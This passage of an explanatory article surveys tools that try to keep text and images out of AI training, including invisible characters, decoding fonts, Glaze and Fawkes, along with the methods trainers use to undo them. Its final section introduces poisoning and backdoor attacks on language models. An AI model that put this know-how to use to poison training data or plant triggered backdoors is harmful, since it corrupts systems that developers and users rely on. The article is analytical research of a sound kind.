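$$\text{Multiset}(x)\subseteq\text{Multiset}(\tilde x),\qquad \frac{\text{EditDist}(x,\tilde x)}{|x|}\le b.$$

Under the first constraint, the owner may add to the original text but not delete or replace any of it. The second limits the additions to a fraction b of the text's length. At b = 0.4 the owner can add about 40 marks per 100 tokens, and at b = 1 about 100.

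The owner first runs the text through a small public model and records the probability it gives each token. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 as this surrogate in all their experiments. They call the tokens with the lowest probabilities "memorisation triggers". These tokens, such as a surname, account for most of the learning, and general knowledge of English doesn't help the model predict them. Liu and colleagues found that largely the same tokens were hard to predict for models of different sizes and families, which matters because the owner doesn't know what model the trainer will use.

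The owner then breaks up those tokens. A zero-width space in the middle of "language" doesn't change how the word looks on screen, but it splits it into four GPT-2 tokens instead of one: "lang", the invisible character, "u" and "age". During training, the model predicts these fragments instead of the whole word.

The owner can also add decoy tokens, extra words that the page's styling hides by shrinking them to nothing or placing them off the screen. Some versions of ExpShield choose words that are very unlikely in context, in the hope that the model will memorise them instead of the original text.

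To test the idea of triggers, Liu and colleagues deleted the hardest 40% of tokens from the training texts. The AUC of one membership inference attack fell from 0.83 to 0.56. But it also fell to 0.68 when they deleted 40% at random, so more than half of the effect came from simply removing text. Their comparison of different marks also suggests that the choice of location is not the main thing. These are results for GPT-2 at b = 0.4, taking the most successful of four attacks each time:

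| Marks | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.953 |
| Random tokens at regular intervals | 0.831 |
| Random tokens at random places | 0.766 |
| Random tokens before hard words | 0.765 |
| Unlikely decoy tokens before hard words | 0.772 |
| Invisible characters inside random words | 0.648 |
| Invisible characters inside hard words | 0.587 |

Random tokens worked equally well wherever they were placed, as long as the spacing was irregular. Liu and colleagues think the model learns to ignore a regular pattern. Decoys did no better than random tokens. Splitting words helped much more, and it was the only method that worked better when applied to the hard words.

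Decoys seem more useful when the owner can add very few marks. With about one mark per 100 tokens, random tokens lowered the AUC only from 0.888 to 0.881, while decoys chosen by a gradient search lowered it to about 0.78. But the owner's surrogate and the trainer's model were both GPT-2 in that experiment, and the search is too slow to run on every text.

Website owners can already use a cruder version of the method, a WordPress plugin called *AI Shield*. It inserts invisible whitespace into the middle of words but doesn't use a model to choose which words. According to its description, this should work until AI companies add a clean-up step.

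### Scoring a single passage

An owner who wants to protect one letter gets little comfort from an average over a dataset. Instance exploitation scores each passage separately, as the logarithm of the ratio of two ranks:

$$\text{Ex}(x)=\ln\frac{\text{rank}_{\text{without}}(x)}{\text{rank}_{\text{with}}(x)}.$$

Each rank is the passage's position in a list of candidate texts, sorted from most to least predictable for a model trained with or without the passage.

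Suppose the passage is one of 10,000 candidates, and it ranks 2,000th for the model that never trained on it and 20th for the model that did. Its instance exploitation is ln(2,000/20), or about 4.6. Someone working down the list would reach it after 20 guesses instead of 2,000. If the owner's marks had kept it at 1,500th in the trained model's ranking, the score would have been ln(2,000/1,500), or about 0.3.

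Comparing the two ranks matters because some texts are predictable to any model. A proverb might rank near the top without being in the training set, so a high rank alone isn't evidence that the model memorised it from this dataset. However, a passage that already ranks first cannot rise, so it scores zero even if training teaches the model to recite it. A high score doesn't prove that the model can recite the passage either, since a passage can rise far up the list and still be hard to reproduce word for word.

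Training a separate model without each passage would take a great deal of computation. Liu and colleagues instead trained one model without any of the protected passages, and estimated the ranks from a curve fitted to a sample of losses. In their experiment with GPT-2 and conversations between patients and doctors, every protected text scored below 0.5 at b = 0.4. At that level, a passage that started at 2,000th would rise no higher than about 1,200th.

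### Results for larger models

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The table below shows results for the version that puts invisible characters inside hard words. The last two columns give the share of training texts that an attack identified while wrongly flagging 1% of the texts not used in training, so random guessing would score 1%.

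| Model and text | AUC, no marks | AUC, b = 0.4 | AUC, b = 1 | Identified, no marks | Identified, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M), patient conversations | 0.888 | 0.594 | 0.590 | 36% | 6% |
| The same, rigged to leak | 0.953 | 0.587 | 0.550 | 55% | 8% |
| OPT-125M, news, rigged to leak | 0.998 | 0.890 | 0.621 | 98% | 5% |
| OPT-350M, company emails | 0.997 | 0.892 | 0.684 | 98% | 12% |
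| Llama 2 (7B), patient conversations | 0.986 | 0.753 | 0.630 | 73% | 6% |
| BLIP-2 (3.8B), picture captions | 1.000 | 0.551 | 0.519 | 98% | 1% |

The fall from 0.95 to 0.55 in the second row comes from the smallest model, with one mark per token, after extra training on similar text had made the model more likely to memorise what followed. Llama 2, the largest model, fell only to 0.63 with the same density of marks and to 0.75 with the lower one. That is still a large reduction, and the attack fails almost completely if the attacker can tolerate few false accusations.

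The starting values are unusually high because Liu and colleagues deliberately let the models overfit slightly and scored long blocks of text, which are easier to identify. When they scored texts separately by user, the rigged GPT-2 had an AUC of 0.74 without marks and 0.57 with them. Attacks on ordinary pretrained models often do little better than chance even on unprotected text, so these experiments show that ExpShield reduces heavy memorisation during fine-tuning, but not how much protection it would add for one page in a pretraining corpus.

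Liu and colleagues also tried to extract sequences of 10 and 20 tokens from the protected texts, with up to 100,000 attempts for each. The marks lowered the chance of success whether 10%, 50% or 80% of the training texts contained them.

#### Did the model memorise the marked version?

In one experiment, 80% of the texts were protected, with one mark per token. The model learned the marked text quickly, as its training loss, which includes the marks, fell to 2.35, compared with 3.56 for a model trained on clean text. But its loss on the protected texts themselves fell only from 4.22 to 4.02, while training on clean text lowered it to 3.59. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model learned a lot about the marks and little about the protected texts.

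The model might instead have learned the texts with the marks in them. If a chatbot recites an essay with a zero-width space in every third word, a reader still sees the essay. Liu and colleagues argue that companies should filter invisible characters out of both prompts and answers anyway, so that nothing a user types will match the marked version. But filtering the answers would turn a marked recitation into a clean one. The hidden tokens also leave such a strong trace in the trained model that they suggest using them as a data watermark. Their main results concern the original wording, so a more direct test would give the model the marked opening of a passage and measure, ignoring the marks, how much of the rest it produces.

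#### Effects on the rest of the dataset

ExpShield slightly worsened the model in these experiments, though it isn't supposed to. A trainer who kept the protected texts got somewhat higher perplexity on new text than one who removed them. With 5% of the texts protected, perplexity rose by 0.26 if the trainer kept them and 0.17 if the trainer removed them, compared with training on all the texts unprotected. With 80% protected, the increases were 10.9 and 8.6. When every text was protected, the model could end up worse than before fine-tuning.

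ExpShield can also harm owners who don't use it. When 80% of the texts were protected, the remaining 20% became the unusual ones, and the model exposed them more than it would have if nobody had used ExpShield. When 5% were protected, the unprotected texts were slightly safer than if nobody had used it. The web is much closer to the second case, but a specialist forum where most members used the tool might be closer to the first.

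#### Filtering and further training

Liu and colleagues tested whether a trainer could detect the marks by looking for text with unusual perplexity or unusual embeddings. Neither method separated protected text from ordinary text well. They discuss this result for light protection, at around b = 0.1, but the best protection in the table needed ten times as many marks. They expect a quality filter to discard heavily marked text entirely.

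They then continued to train GPT-2 on new, clean text, because earlier research had found that further training can bring back memorised secrets. The protected texts became harder to identify, and the AUC fell from 0.75 to about 0.6.

None of this covers a trainer who deletes the marks. Liu and colleagues mainly address trainers who ignore robots.txt but don't try to get around the protection. They argue that stripping the marks from hundreds of billions of tokens would be costly and legally risky. The legal argument may have some force, but the cost argument is weak for invisible characters, because the work of removing them grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and the trainer has to process every token anyway.

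### Fonts that put different text in the code

A trainer can recover the original text by deleting ExpShield's marks, because that text is still in the page's code. Using the two fonts removes the original text from the code.

ShieldFont, a free web font from the Brazilian design studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype, displays some of the words in a page's code as different words. If the owner wants readers to see "The council closed the library in March", the code might contain "The council painted the bakery in March", and the font would draw "painted" as "closed" and "bakery" as "library". It does this with glyph substitution, a standard font feature that draws a sequence of characters as a different shape. Fonts normally use it to join pairs of letters neatly, as Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* explains.

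About a quarter of the words change. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the makers sorted English words into roughly 250 grammatical pools so that each replacement has the same form as the original, such as a plural noun for a plural noun. They want the decoy text to be fluent enough to pass a trainer's quality filter but too inaccurate to be useful.

The first part mostly fails, at least with the filter tested, FineWeb-Edu, which selects educational text. Of the passages that passed it before the substitution, only about one in ten passed afterwards. This is plausible given ShieldFont's *Live demo*, where the code of a sample blog post contains the phrase "why I beefed microwaving that". Filtering still keeps the text out of the corpus, but it also means that models are rarely trained on the false version.

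The makers also found that 55.8% of the altered passages no longer made the original factual claim. The other 44.2% still did, so a model could learn those facts from the decoy text. These figures don't measure what a model trained on the altered text would learn.

Sans AI replaces characters instead of words. RMIT University in Melbourne launched it in December 2026 with the advertising agency TBWA\Melbourne and the Australian Writers' Guild. If the owner writes "It rained all night", the document's code contains arbitrary numbers in place of the letters, and a custom font draws each number as the right letter. Each document gets different numbers and a different font, so learning which number stands for which letter in one document doesn't help with the next.

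In *Sans AI*, the programmer MacWright (2026) examined the tool's output. The numbers come from Unicode's private use area, a range with no standard characters. The tool also reverses the order of the letters in short runs, scatters invisible characters among them, and writes the whole font into the page's code. The output includes a hidden English notice with a request that AI systems not read or reproduce the text and a reservation of the author's data mining rights.

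MacWright also found that the option for social media posts swaps Latin letters for similar-looking Cyrillic ones instead of using a font. It also stores words backwards, with control characters that make the browser display them forwards. A scraper that drops the control characters gets "yakO" for "Okay". This scheme is simpler than the private codes, and a short program could reverse it.

The web version stops ordinary text extraction. In *Sans AI is a font readable by humans but not by AI*, Bledsoe (2026) used the tool on an article about it. A scraped copy contains the headline, the site's summary for search engines, and the notice to AI systems, but no readable words from the protected passages. A model trained on this copy could not memorise those passages, whereas ExpShield only makes memorisation less likely. The model could still learn the article's topic from the summary.

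### Reading the page as a picture

Both fonts have to show people the real words, so a program can take a screenshot and use optical character recognition (OCR) to recover the text from the image. The same approach removes ExpShield's invisible marks. *New 'Machine Resistant' Font Can't Be Read By AI* (Gach, 2026) reports that Sans AI's makers acknowledge this limit and are trying to stop mass "passive scraping", not someone with a screenshot.

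The Inclusive Lens' *Sans AI reads fine to AI* (2026), a post by a blogger who uses a screen reader, reports an independent test. The blogger gave Anthropic's model Claude a one-page PDF made with Sans AI. Extracting the text produced nothing, but Claude then looked at the page as an image and read every word of its nine paragraphs within seconds. So a text cloak may not stop an AI assistant from reading a page for a user if the assistant can also view the page as an image.

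For training data, the obstacle is cost. Liu and colleagues estimate that OCR costs 100 to 300 times as much as extracting text from HTML, and suggest that this is one reason why developers of large models use HTML. They don't show how they arrived at the estimate. Even if it is right, it overstates the owner's protection, because the trainer doesn't have to use OCR on every page. If a fraction s of pages needs it and it costs k times as much, the total cost of extraction becomes

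$$1+s(k-1)$$

times what it was. With one page in a thousand cloaked, a k of 100 to 300 raises the total by about 10% to 30%. With one page in a hundred cloaked, the total roughly doubles or quadruples. Extraction is a small expense next to training a large model, so a trainer who wanted the cloaked pages could probably afford them at either level.

The trainer first has to notice which pages are cloaked. Sans AI makes that easy, since ordinary prose doesn't consist of private-use characters. ShieldFont's decoys are harder to spot from the extracted text alone, but the page's code has other signs. The demo has a panel that shows what a crawler could look for.

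The trainer might not need OCR for the whole page either, because the owner must send every visitor the font that decodes the text. A program could draw each character in a Sans AI font once, identify its letter, and then decode the page by looking up each character's number. MacWright extracted one of these fonts from the page, opened it in an ordinary font viewer, and found 395 characters, far fewer than a long article contains. Because the font is part of the page's code, an archived copy of the HTML would include it.

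Most trainers currently have little reason to decode cloaked pages. They discard most of the pages they crawl, and losing a few thousand unreadable ones makes no difference. That would change if a large newspaper cloaked its whole archive, because the pages would be valuable and one decoding program would work on all of them. The fonts therefore protect obscure writers better than prominent ones, and they work better for everyone while few people use them.

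Some designers have also tried to defeat screenshots. Decoy Font, from the company Mixfont, draws each letter as a fine outline over a different, blurred letter. People tend to notice a different letter from the one image-reading models pick up. But when the second message is gibberish, some chatbots treat it as suspicious and offer to help analyse it, according to Dezeen's *Decoy Font by Mixfont* (2026). Mixfont's Ghost Font is a video in which the words consist of dots moving against other moving dots, so a single frame contains only noise. A reviewer quoted by The Inclusive Lens found it hard on the eyes within seconds, so few people would read a long essay that way.

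### Readers who need the underlying text

Many people use software to read or work with a page's text. A screen reader speaks the text aloud or sends it to a braille display, using the same underlying characters that a scraper collects. Copying, translation and searching within a page also use those characters.

The Inclusive Lens opened the Sans AI document with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. In two programs VoiceOver announced that the content was empty, and in Chrome it read nothing aloud. Its image recognition produced a three-sentence summary that changed from one attempt to the next. A blind reader therefore couldn't get the full article, although the AI system that the font was supposed to keep out could.

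RMIT warns users that the tool may affect copying, searching and automatic translation, but its warning doesn't mention screen readers. The web version's hidden notice doesn't help blind readers either, because the code hides it from screen readers. The Inclusive Lens argues that the output by definition fails the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard. The guidelines define text as characters that software can identify as human language. Under that definition, a Sans AI document contains only pictures of letters, with no text alternative.

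ShieldFont makes a more serious attempt to solve the problem. It hides the decoy words from screen readers and includes the real words in encrypted form. When a reader presses a button, the browser spends several seconds solving a computational puzzle to unlock them. Presumably one reader can tolerate the delay, while a crawler would need a lot of computing time to unlock millions of pages. A trainer who cared about a particular site could still unlock its text.

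The instruction to hide the decoys from screen readers doesn't work reliably. The makers acknowledge that Safari, the default browser on every iPhone, ignores it, so VoiceOver reads the decoys aloud. When the blogger behind The Inclusive Lens tried the demo in Chrome, VoiceOver read out random words there too, and the blogger couldn't find the unlock button. The page's code does contain a button and a notice for people who use screen readers, custom fonts or translators, but these don't help someone whose software doesn't present them.

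ExpShield interferes much less, because the real words remain in the page's code. Liu and colleagues say that screen reading, text selection and searching within the page still work even with an invisible character in every word, and that translation works for most words. They don't report testing this with people who use screen readers. Hidden decoy words are riskier than invisible characters, and Liu and colleagues recommend using fewer than about one decoy per ten tokens. Thai and Khmer need different treatment, because they use zero-width characters to mark where a line may break.

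Being harder to find through web search is a bigger drawback. Liu and colleagues suggest that owners mark protected pages "noindex", which tells search engines not to list them, so that the hidden text doesn't cause mismatches. That may be fine for a private letter, but an essayist who depends on search engines for readers would lose much of the intended audience. With the fonts, a search engine that reads only a page's code would index ShieldFont's decoys or Sans AI's meaningless codes, so a search for a phrase from the essay would probably not find it.

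These problems are hard to fix because anything that gives screen readers and search engines the real text in a standard form also gives it to scrapers. ShieldFont's makers advise owners not to use the font on content that accessibility law covers. They say their own workaround makes a shielded page "humane" but does not make it compliant.

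## Do the protections survive a trainer who tries to undo them?

An adaptive trainer knows that some of the collected text may be protected and changes the data or the training to undo it. In most experiments on text, the trainer either ignores the protection or tries a few ready-made remedies. A determined trainer has six broad options:

| What the trainer does | Works best against | Works worst against |
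|---|---|---|
| Normalises the text, for example by deleting invisible characters or reading the page from a screenshot | Invisible characters and special fonts | Changed words |
| Filters out suspicious passages or documents | Repeated warnings and telltale words that show up in a count | Fluent rewording |
| Paraphrases the text with another language model | Inserted words and wording tuned to a surrogate | Warnings and cues that a faithful rewrite keeps |
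| Adds clean data | Codes for labels, which stop paying off when many examples lack them | Changes that damage the model |
| Changes the training, for example by adding a last stage on clean text | Shortcuts | Text cloaks, because the real words are missing |
| Starts from a stronger model | Shortcuts and changes tuned to a weaker surrogate | Text cloaks, for the same reason |

Like filtering, paraphrasing can give the owner part of what they wanted, because it keeps a text's facts but loses its wording. That might satisfy a poet, but not a publisher of exam questions, who needs to protect the content as well.

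### The record in images

Researchers have been attacking protected pictures for much longer than protected text. In 2021, Huang and colleagues used faint noise to lower a classifier's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs from about 95% to 20%. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tracked such a classifier through its training. The classifier at first learned what the pictures showed, but after the third pass over the data, its accuracy on clean pictures collapsed. The layers nearest the input had switched to learning the noise, and their output was misleading for the later layers.

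Their countermeasure detects the switch during training. Noise patterns separate the classes much more cleanly than real pictures do, so after each pass the program measures how tightly the network's internal activity clusters. If the clusters are too tight, the program goes back to the previous checkpoint and slows learning in the early layers. The full method also recolours pictures at random and finishes with ordinary fine-tuning. Averaged over six kinds of network, it raised accuracy from 21.5% to 88.5%, compared with 93.2% for ordinary training on clean pictures. Training took about five times as long.

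Accuracy recovered less fully in other cases. Against the most resistant of the seven protections tested, average accuracy rose from 13.6% to 67.4%. On larger photographs in 100 classes, one network's accuracy recovered to only 40.5% against Huang and colleagues' noise, about half what it reached when trained on clean images.

Protection for artists has a similar history. A forger can fine-tune an image generator on a few of an artist's pictures to produce new ones in the same style. Glaze, a free tool, makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. An image generator first compresses a picture into a list of numbers, and Glaze chooses changes that make those numbers resemble the ones for a picture in another style, so the forger's model learns the wrong style. Nightshade, a poisoning tool from the same developers, alters pictures of dogs, for example, so that a generator trained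 on enough of them draws something else when a user asks for a dog.

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists. For each artist, the researchers fine-tuned one image generator on 18 protected pictures and another on unprotected ones. Crowd workers then compared the two generators' output for ten prompts, judging both style and quality. Workers would prefer the output of the generator trained on protected pictures half the time if the protection had no effect, and never if it worked perfectly.

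Glaze protected art poorly even when the forger made no attempt to defeat it. With a standard fine-tuning script, the workers preferred the forgery from protected art over the one from unprotected art 30% of the time, whereas the developers' own evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences between the two scripts, which an artist can't control. Their best countermeasure adds random noise to the picture and then runs an upscaler, a program that sharpens images and has learned to remove that kind of noise. It raised the median to 40% or more for all three tools, so the typical artist kept a little protection and the luckiest kept considerably more. When the forger could pick the best of four methods for each picture, the workers preferred the forgeries at least as often as the ones from unprotected art. That comparison gives the forger four attempts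 on protected art and only one on unprotected art, but a real forger can make four attempts too.

Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which resists these particular attacks. LightShed, a more general removal tool from 2025, trains a network on pairs of clean and protected pictures to reconstruct only the added pattern. An attacker can make as many pairs as needed by running a public protection tool on ordinary pictures. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed then measures the entropy of the reconstruction, which is roughly how much information the pattern contains. If the entropy is above a threshold, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern. The method works on Glaze and on changes like Nightshade's because such patterns are more regular than the pictures underneath. *Off-The-Shelf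 Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that attackers can now skip this training because general-purpose image models can already clean the pictures.

A trainer could adapt LightShed's method to text by running RegText or ExpShield on a million clean pages and training a model to reverse the changes. An owner could keep the tool secret to try to prevent this, but then few other owners could use it.

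### The owner publishes once

The owner has to choose a protection before publication, while the trainer can choose a countermeasure at any time afterwards. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examines the consequences of this for Fawkes and LowKey, which alter people's photographs so that a facial recognition system trained on them fails to recognise the same people in new, unaltered photographs. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads.

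Both tools worked against the system the researchers first tested, which misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. The researchers then ran the tools on photographs of other people and fine-tuned the system to recognise each person with or without the changes. After that, protected users were no harder to recognise than anyone else. The protection also made its users easy to pick out, because a separate detector, tested on people it had not seen in training, found protected photographs with 99.8% precision and recall.

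A trainer who knew nothing about the tools could wait for better models. The first version of Fawkes failed against every system except the one its developers had used as a surrogate. The 2021 update fooled several older systems, but not MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace too, but it failed against a system that the researchers built by fine-tuning CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey.

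The update also did little for users who already had photographs online with the old protection. When half of a user's photographs had the old protection and half the new, one system that the new version fooled completely made errors only 6% of the time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an arms race in which each side keeps responding to the other, because a trainer who gets around an old protection can use the old photographs and ignore the new ones. Even a perfect tool would come too late for most people, because unprotected photographs of them are already online.

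Part of this applies to text too. An owner who adopts a special font tomorrow cannot change the pages that Common Crawl saved last year. The risk that someone defeats a protection also accumulates over time. If that risk were one in five each year, the protection would have about an 11% chance of lasting ten years.

But an old article can't replace a new one the way an old photograph of a face can, because it doesn't contain this year's news. A trainer who wants the new article has to get past its protection. The trainer also loses more by waiting for a way around the protection if the text loses value quickly. Six months of protection may be enough for a market report, but a novel would need decades.

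### Why pretrained models are harder to mislead

Early work on unlearnable pictures mostly tested networks that started with random parameters. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One protection had limited a new network to 10.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing. A pretrained network of the same design reached 82.7% on the same protected pictures, compared with 84.1% on clean ones. It reached 61.8% on pictures protected with Huang and colleagues' noise.

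To check that pretraining had weakened the protection, the researchers replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time. The protection grew stronger with each replacement. Their explanation is that an untrained network can learn to use the noise more easily than the picture, while a pretrained network already has features for wings and wheels and can quickly connect them to the labels. Newer network designs resisted the protections even better, and still reached over 90% accuracy against one of them.

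Developing the noise on a pretrained surrogate seems like the obvious fix, but it made little difference to two of the three methods they tried it on. Their own method, BAIT, ties the noise to wrong answers:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^\star}(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^\star=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big),\quad i\neq j.$$

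Here xⁱ is a picture from class i, yⁱ is its label, and δⁱ is the noise for that class. The surrogate first trains on bird pictures with bird noise, labelled as birds. The method then adjusts the ship noise until the surrogate classifies a bird picture with that noise as a ship. Noise that can override a picture's content in this way is also strong enough to draw the network away from that content during training. With BAIT, the pretrained network reached only 14.4% accuracy. The protection survived moderate JPEG compression, but under the heaviest compression accuracy rose to 68.1%, compared with 74.0% for clean pictures compressed the same way.

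These findings help explain why an inserted code that works on a small classifier may do little to a language model that can already interpret film reviews. BAIT shows that protection can still work against a model with earlier training. Like TextCloak, it simulates training and searches for harmful changes. But BAIT needs a fixed set of labels, and Li and colleagues protected every training picture.

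### Attempts at a guarantee

An owner who cannot test the trainer's model would like a proof that the protection will hold. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, base theirs on the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier:

$$\text{Bayes error}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1-\max_c\,p(y=c\mid x)\,\big].$$

If 70% of the pictures that look a certain way show cats and 30% show dogs, the best guess is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time. No training method can do better on such pictures, and this minimum error rate is called the Bayes error. The researchers estimate it by comparing each picture with others that a neural network represents similarly. They then shift pictures slightly towards other classes, which makes the classes overlap. On CIFAR-10, this raised the estimated Bayes error from 5.7% to 24.5%.

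Zhang and colleagues designed their method for training sets that also contain clean pictures. A classifier trained on a clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.2% accuracy. Adding the other half with Huang and colleagues' noise raised that to 92.5%, which Zhang and colleagues count as a failure. That is right if the owner wants to harm the classifier, but adding the other half clean would have raised accuracy to 95.1%, so the noise still prevented about two thirds of the gain. Adding the other half with Zhang and colleagues' changes instead lowered accuracy to 69.7%.

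The theorem is weaker than the title suggests. It states that the estimated Bayes error will not fall if the method takes small enough steps. The estimate is also for the altered pictures, while the trainer cares about clean ones. If someone mislabels one picture in ten at random, the Bayes error is at least 10%, but a classifier with enough data can still learn the right rule and make no mistakes on correctly labelled pictures. In the paper's own test, adversarial training on the protected pictures reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 28.1% for ordinary training.

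Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, do put a ceiling on clean accuracy, but only for some classifiers. The owner trains a surrogate on the protected pictures, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to its parameters 1,000 times, and measures the accuracy of each variant on clean pictures. The ceiling is roughly the accuracy at the quantile

$$\bar q=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big),$$

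where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It holds with probability at least q for a classifier whose parameters come from the same random distribution, even if the centre of that distribution moves by a distance of up to η. With q = 0.9, η = 1 and σ = 0.8, the quantile is 0.994, so the ceiling is close to the best of the 1,000 results. For CIFAR-10 it was 13.7%.

But a trainer searches for good parameters rather than drawing them at random. When Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on their protected pictures, its accuracy was 11.6%, and further training on a fifth of the clean training set raised it to 72.4%. The ceiling did not apply to that classifier. The same experiments are evidence against the claim, made in the 2025 survey by Li and colleagues, that unlearnable data often disrupts learning irreversibly.

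Wang and colleagues also tried their certificate on text, using short film reviews with the gradient-chosen word changes from *Make Text Unlearnable*. The surrogate was an LSTM, an older and much smaller kind of network than today's language models. The certified ceiling on accuracy was 61%, where guessing between the two labels would score 50%. They note that a small proportion of protected examples in a clean dataset will not hinder training, which they present as an advantage for authorised users. The Bayes error method has only been tested on image classification, and neither guarantee limits what a language model can learn from an essay.

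### Can a machine recover whatever a person can read?

A simple argument suggests that no protection can be proven to work against every possible trainer. A program can capture the same screen that a person reads. If the program can read as well as a person, it can write out a clean copy of any text a person can read, and a model can train on that copy.

A trainer can almost certainly undo protections that rely on fonts or invisible characters, as long as the program can load the page. A login or paywall may stop the program, but that protects the text by restricting access, and it also turns away some readers. Lettering such as Decoy Font, which people and machines read differently, will work only until machines get better at reading it, and the history of facial recognition tools suggests they will.

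The argument is weaker when the owner has changed the words. A screenshot of a RegText news item still contains the stray word "piston". A person skips over it, and a language model could write a version without it. That version would preserve what the reader understood, but the original wording might be lost to both readers and the model.

Recovering the meaning also doesn't guarantee that the text becomes useful for training again. Much of TextCloak's effect survived paraphrasing, perhaps because the paraphrases kept the harmful cues. The argument implies that some program could produce a harmless version, but a trainer has to find that program and may not know that anything is wrong.

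### What it costs to undo a protection

An owner can grant all this and reply that a protection only has to cost more than the text is worth to the trainer. People lock bicycles for a similar reason, although any lock can be cut. Undoing a protection pays if

$$v > c+\frac{F}{N},$$

where v is what one recovered page adds to the model's value, c is the cost of recovering each page, F is the one-off cost of building the tool, and N is the number of pages the tool opens.

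Suppose, for illustration, a decoder for a special font costs $20,000 to build and test, and loading a page and reading it as an image costs a tenth of a cent.

| Who uses the font | Pages that one decoder opens | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|
| One writer with a private scheme | 100 | $200 |
| Many sites with the same popular font | 1,000,000 | 2.1 cents |
| A newspaper with a private scheme for its archive | 2,000,000 | 1.1 cents |

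An ordinary page is probably worth close to nothing. Even after removing duplicates, the developers of Olmo 3 discarded about two thirds of their web documents. A trainer who can't read one page can replace it with a similar discarded page for free, so even the popular font might be enough to keep the trainer away. But if the newspaper's articles were worth ten cents each, the trainer could spend $22,000 to obtain $200,000 worth of text.

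The answer depends heavily on F. If better programming tools cut the cost of a decoder to $200, undoing the private scheme would cost $2 per page, and undoing the popular font would cost about an eighth of a cent per page. For ExpShield's invisible characters, both F and c are almost zero, so the trainer may as well delete them from every page.

ShieldFont's computational puzzle is also cheap to solve, so it mainly makes human readers wait. If it takes five seconds per page and a processor costs five cents an hour, solving it for a million pages takes about 1,400 hours of processor time and costs about $70.

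When a protection works by changing words, finding the affected text may take more work than fixing it, because checking each data source may require another training run. The extra runs are a nuisance for a small fine-tuning job. Nobody would pretrain a large model many times to find one website, but one website is also unlikely to cause a noticeable failure.

### The gap between fine-tuning and pretraining

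Researchers have tested RegText, TextCloak, Disclaimer Injection and ExpShield only by fine-tuning, except for one Disclaimer Injection experiment that used continued pretraining. None of these tests involved training a large language model from scratch on a web corpus that included a few protected sites.

One owner's text would be a much smaller share of a large model's training data than the protected text was in the ExpShield experiments. An essay of 2,000 tokens would be about one part in three billion of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens. A newspaper archive of two million articles, at 1,000 tokens each, would be 0.034% of them. The smallest protected share in the ExpShield experiments was 5%, about 150 times the newspaper's share.

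How much this matters depends on what the owner wants to achieve. A model learns a shortcut only if it is common enough in the training data, and a single site's shortcut would almost never help the model predict anything. Even when Huang and colleagues added their noise to most of the pictures, the clean fifth was enough to train a good classifier. One website's inserted words are unlikely to hold back a model that also learns from billions of ordinary pages.

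An owner who only wants to deny the trainer a benefit from their text doesn't need to limit the model's overall performance. But one essay contributes so little to pretraining that nobody could measure whether the protected version contributed less.

Memorisation depends more on the passage itself, so ExpShield has a better chance of carrying over to pretraining. Its marks break up the same rare words whatever the rest of the corpus contains. But a model trained on a passage once among trillions of tokens usually memorises much less of it than a model fine-tuned on it repeatedly, so the marks would have less memorisation to prevent.

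Unprotected copies make the owner's position worse. In the facial recognition experiments, a single unprotected photograph sharply reduced the protection of a user whose other photographs were all altered. Unprotected copies of an essay may also exist in an older crawl, a newsletter or a long quotation on someone else's site. The main experiments with the four text methods don't test training sets that contain both a protected passage and a clean copy of it.

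Deduplication might not help the data owner. The trainer may keep a clean copy instead of the protected one, or may fail to match the two and keep both. Tools that look for near-copies usually compare short runs of words or characters, and invisible marks or substituted words break up those runs. In either case, the model would learn the essay from the clean copy, however well the protection worked on the other.

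## Can owners damage models that take their text anyway?

If clean copies of an essay are already online, its owner can't do much to keep models from learning it. The owner can still try to damage those models with poisoned text, which doesn't have to be the essay or anything else the owner cares about.

Poisoned text can damage a model only if the trainer's filters don't catch it. Cloaked text doesn't have to escape detection, because its owner only wants to keep models from learning it. If a trainer finds a newspaper's cloaked archive and throws it out, the newspaper still gets what it wanted.

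Poisoning can damage a model in two very different ways. One is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a certain phrase, called the trigger, appears in its input. The other is a general loss of quality, which would show up in ordinary use. The best-known experiments are about backdoors, but many people who want to poison AI hope to lower its quality in general.

### The 250-document experiment

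Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is far more text than one person could publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

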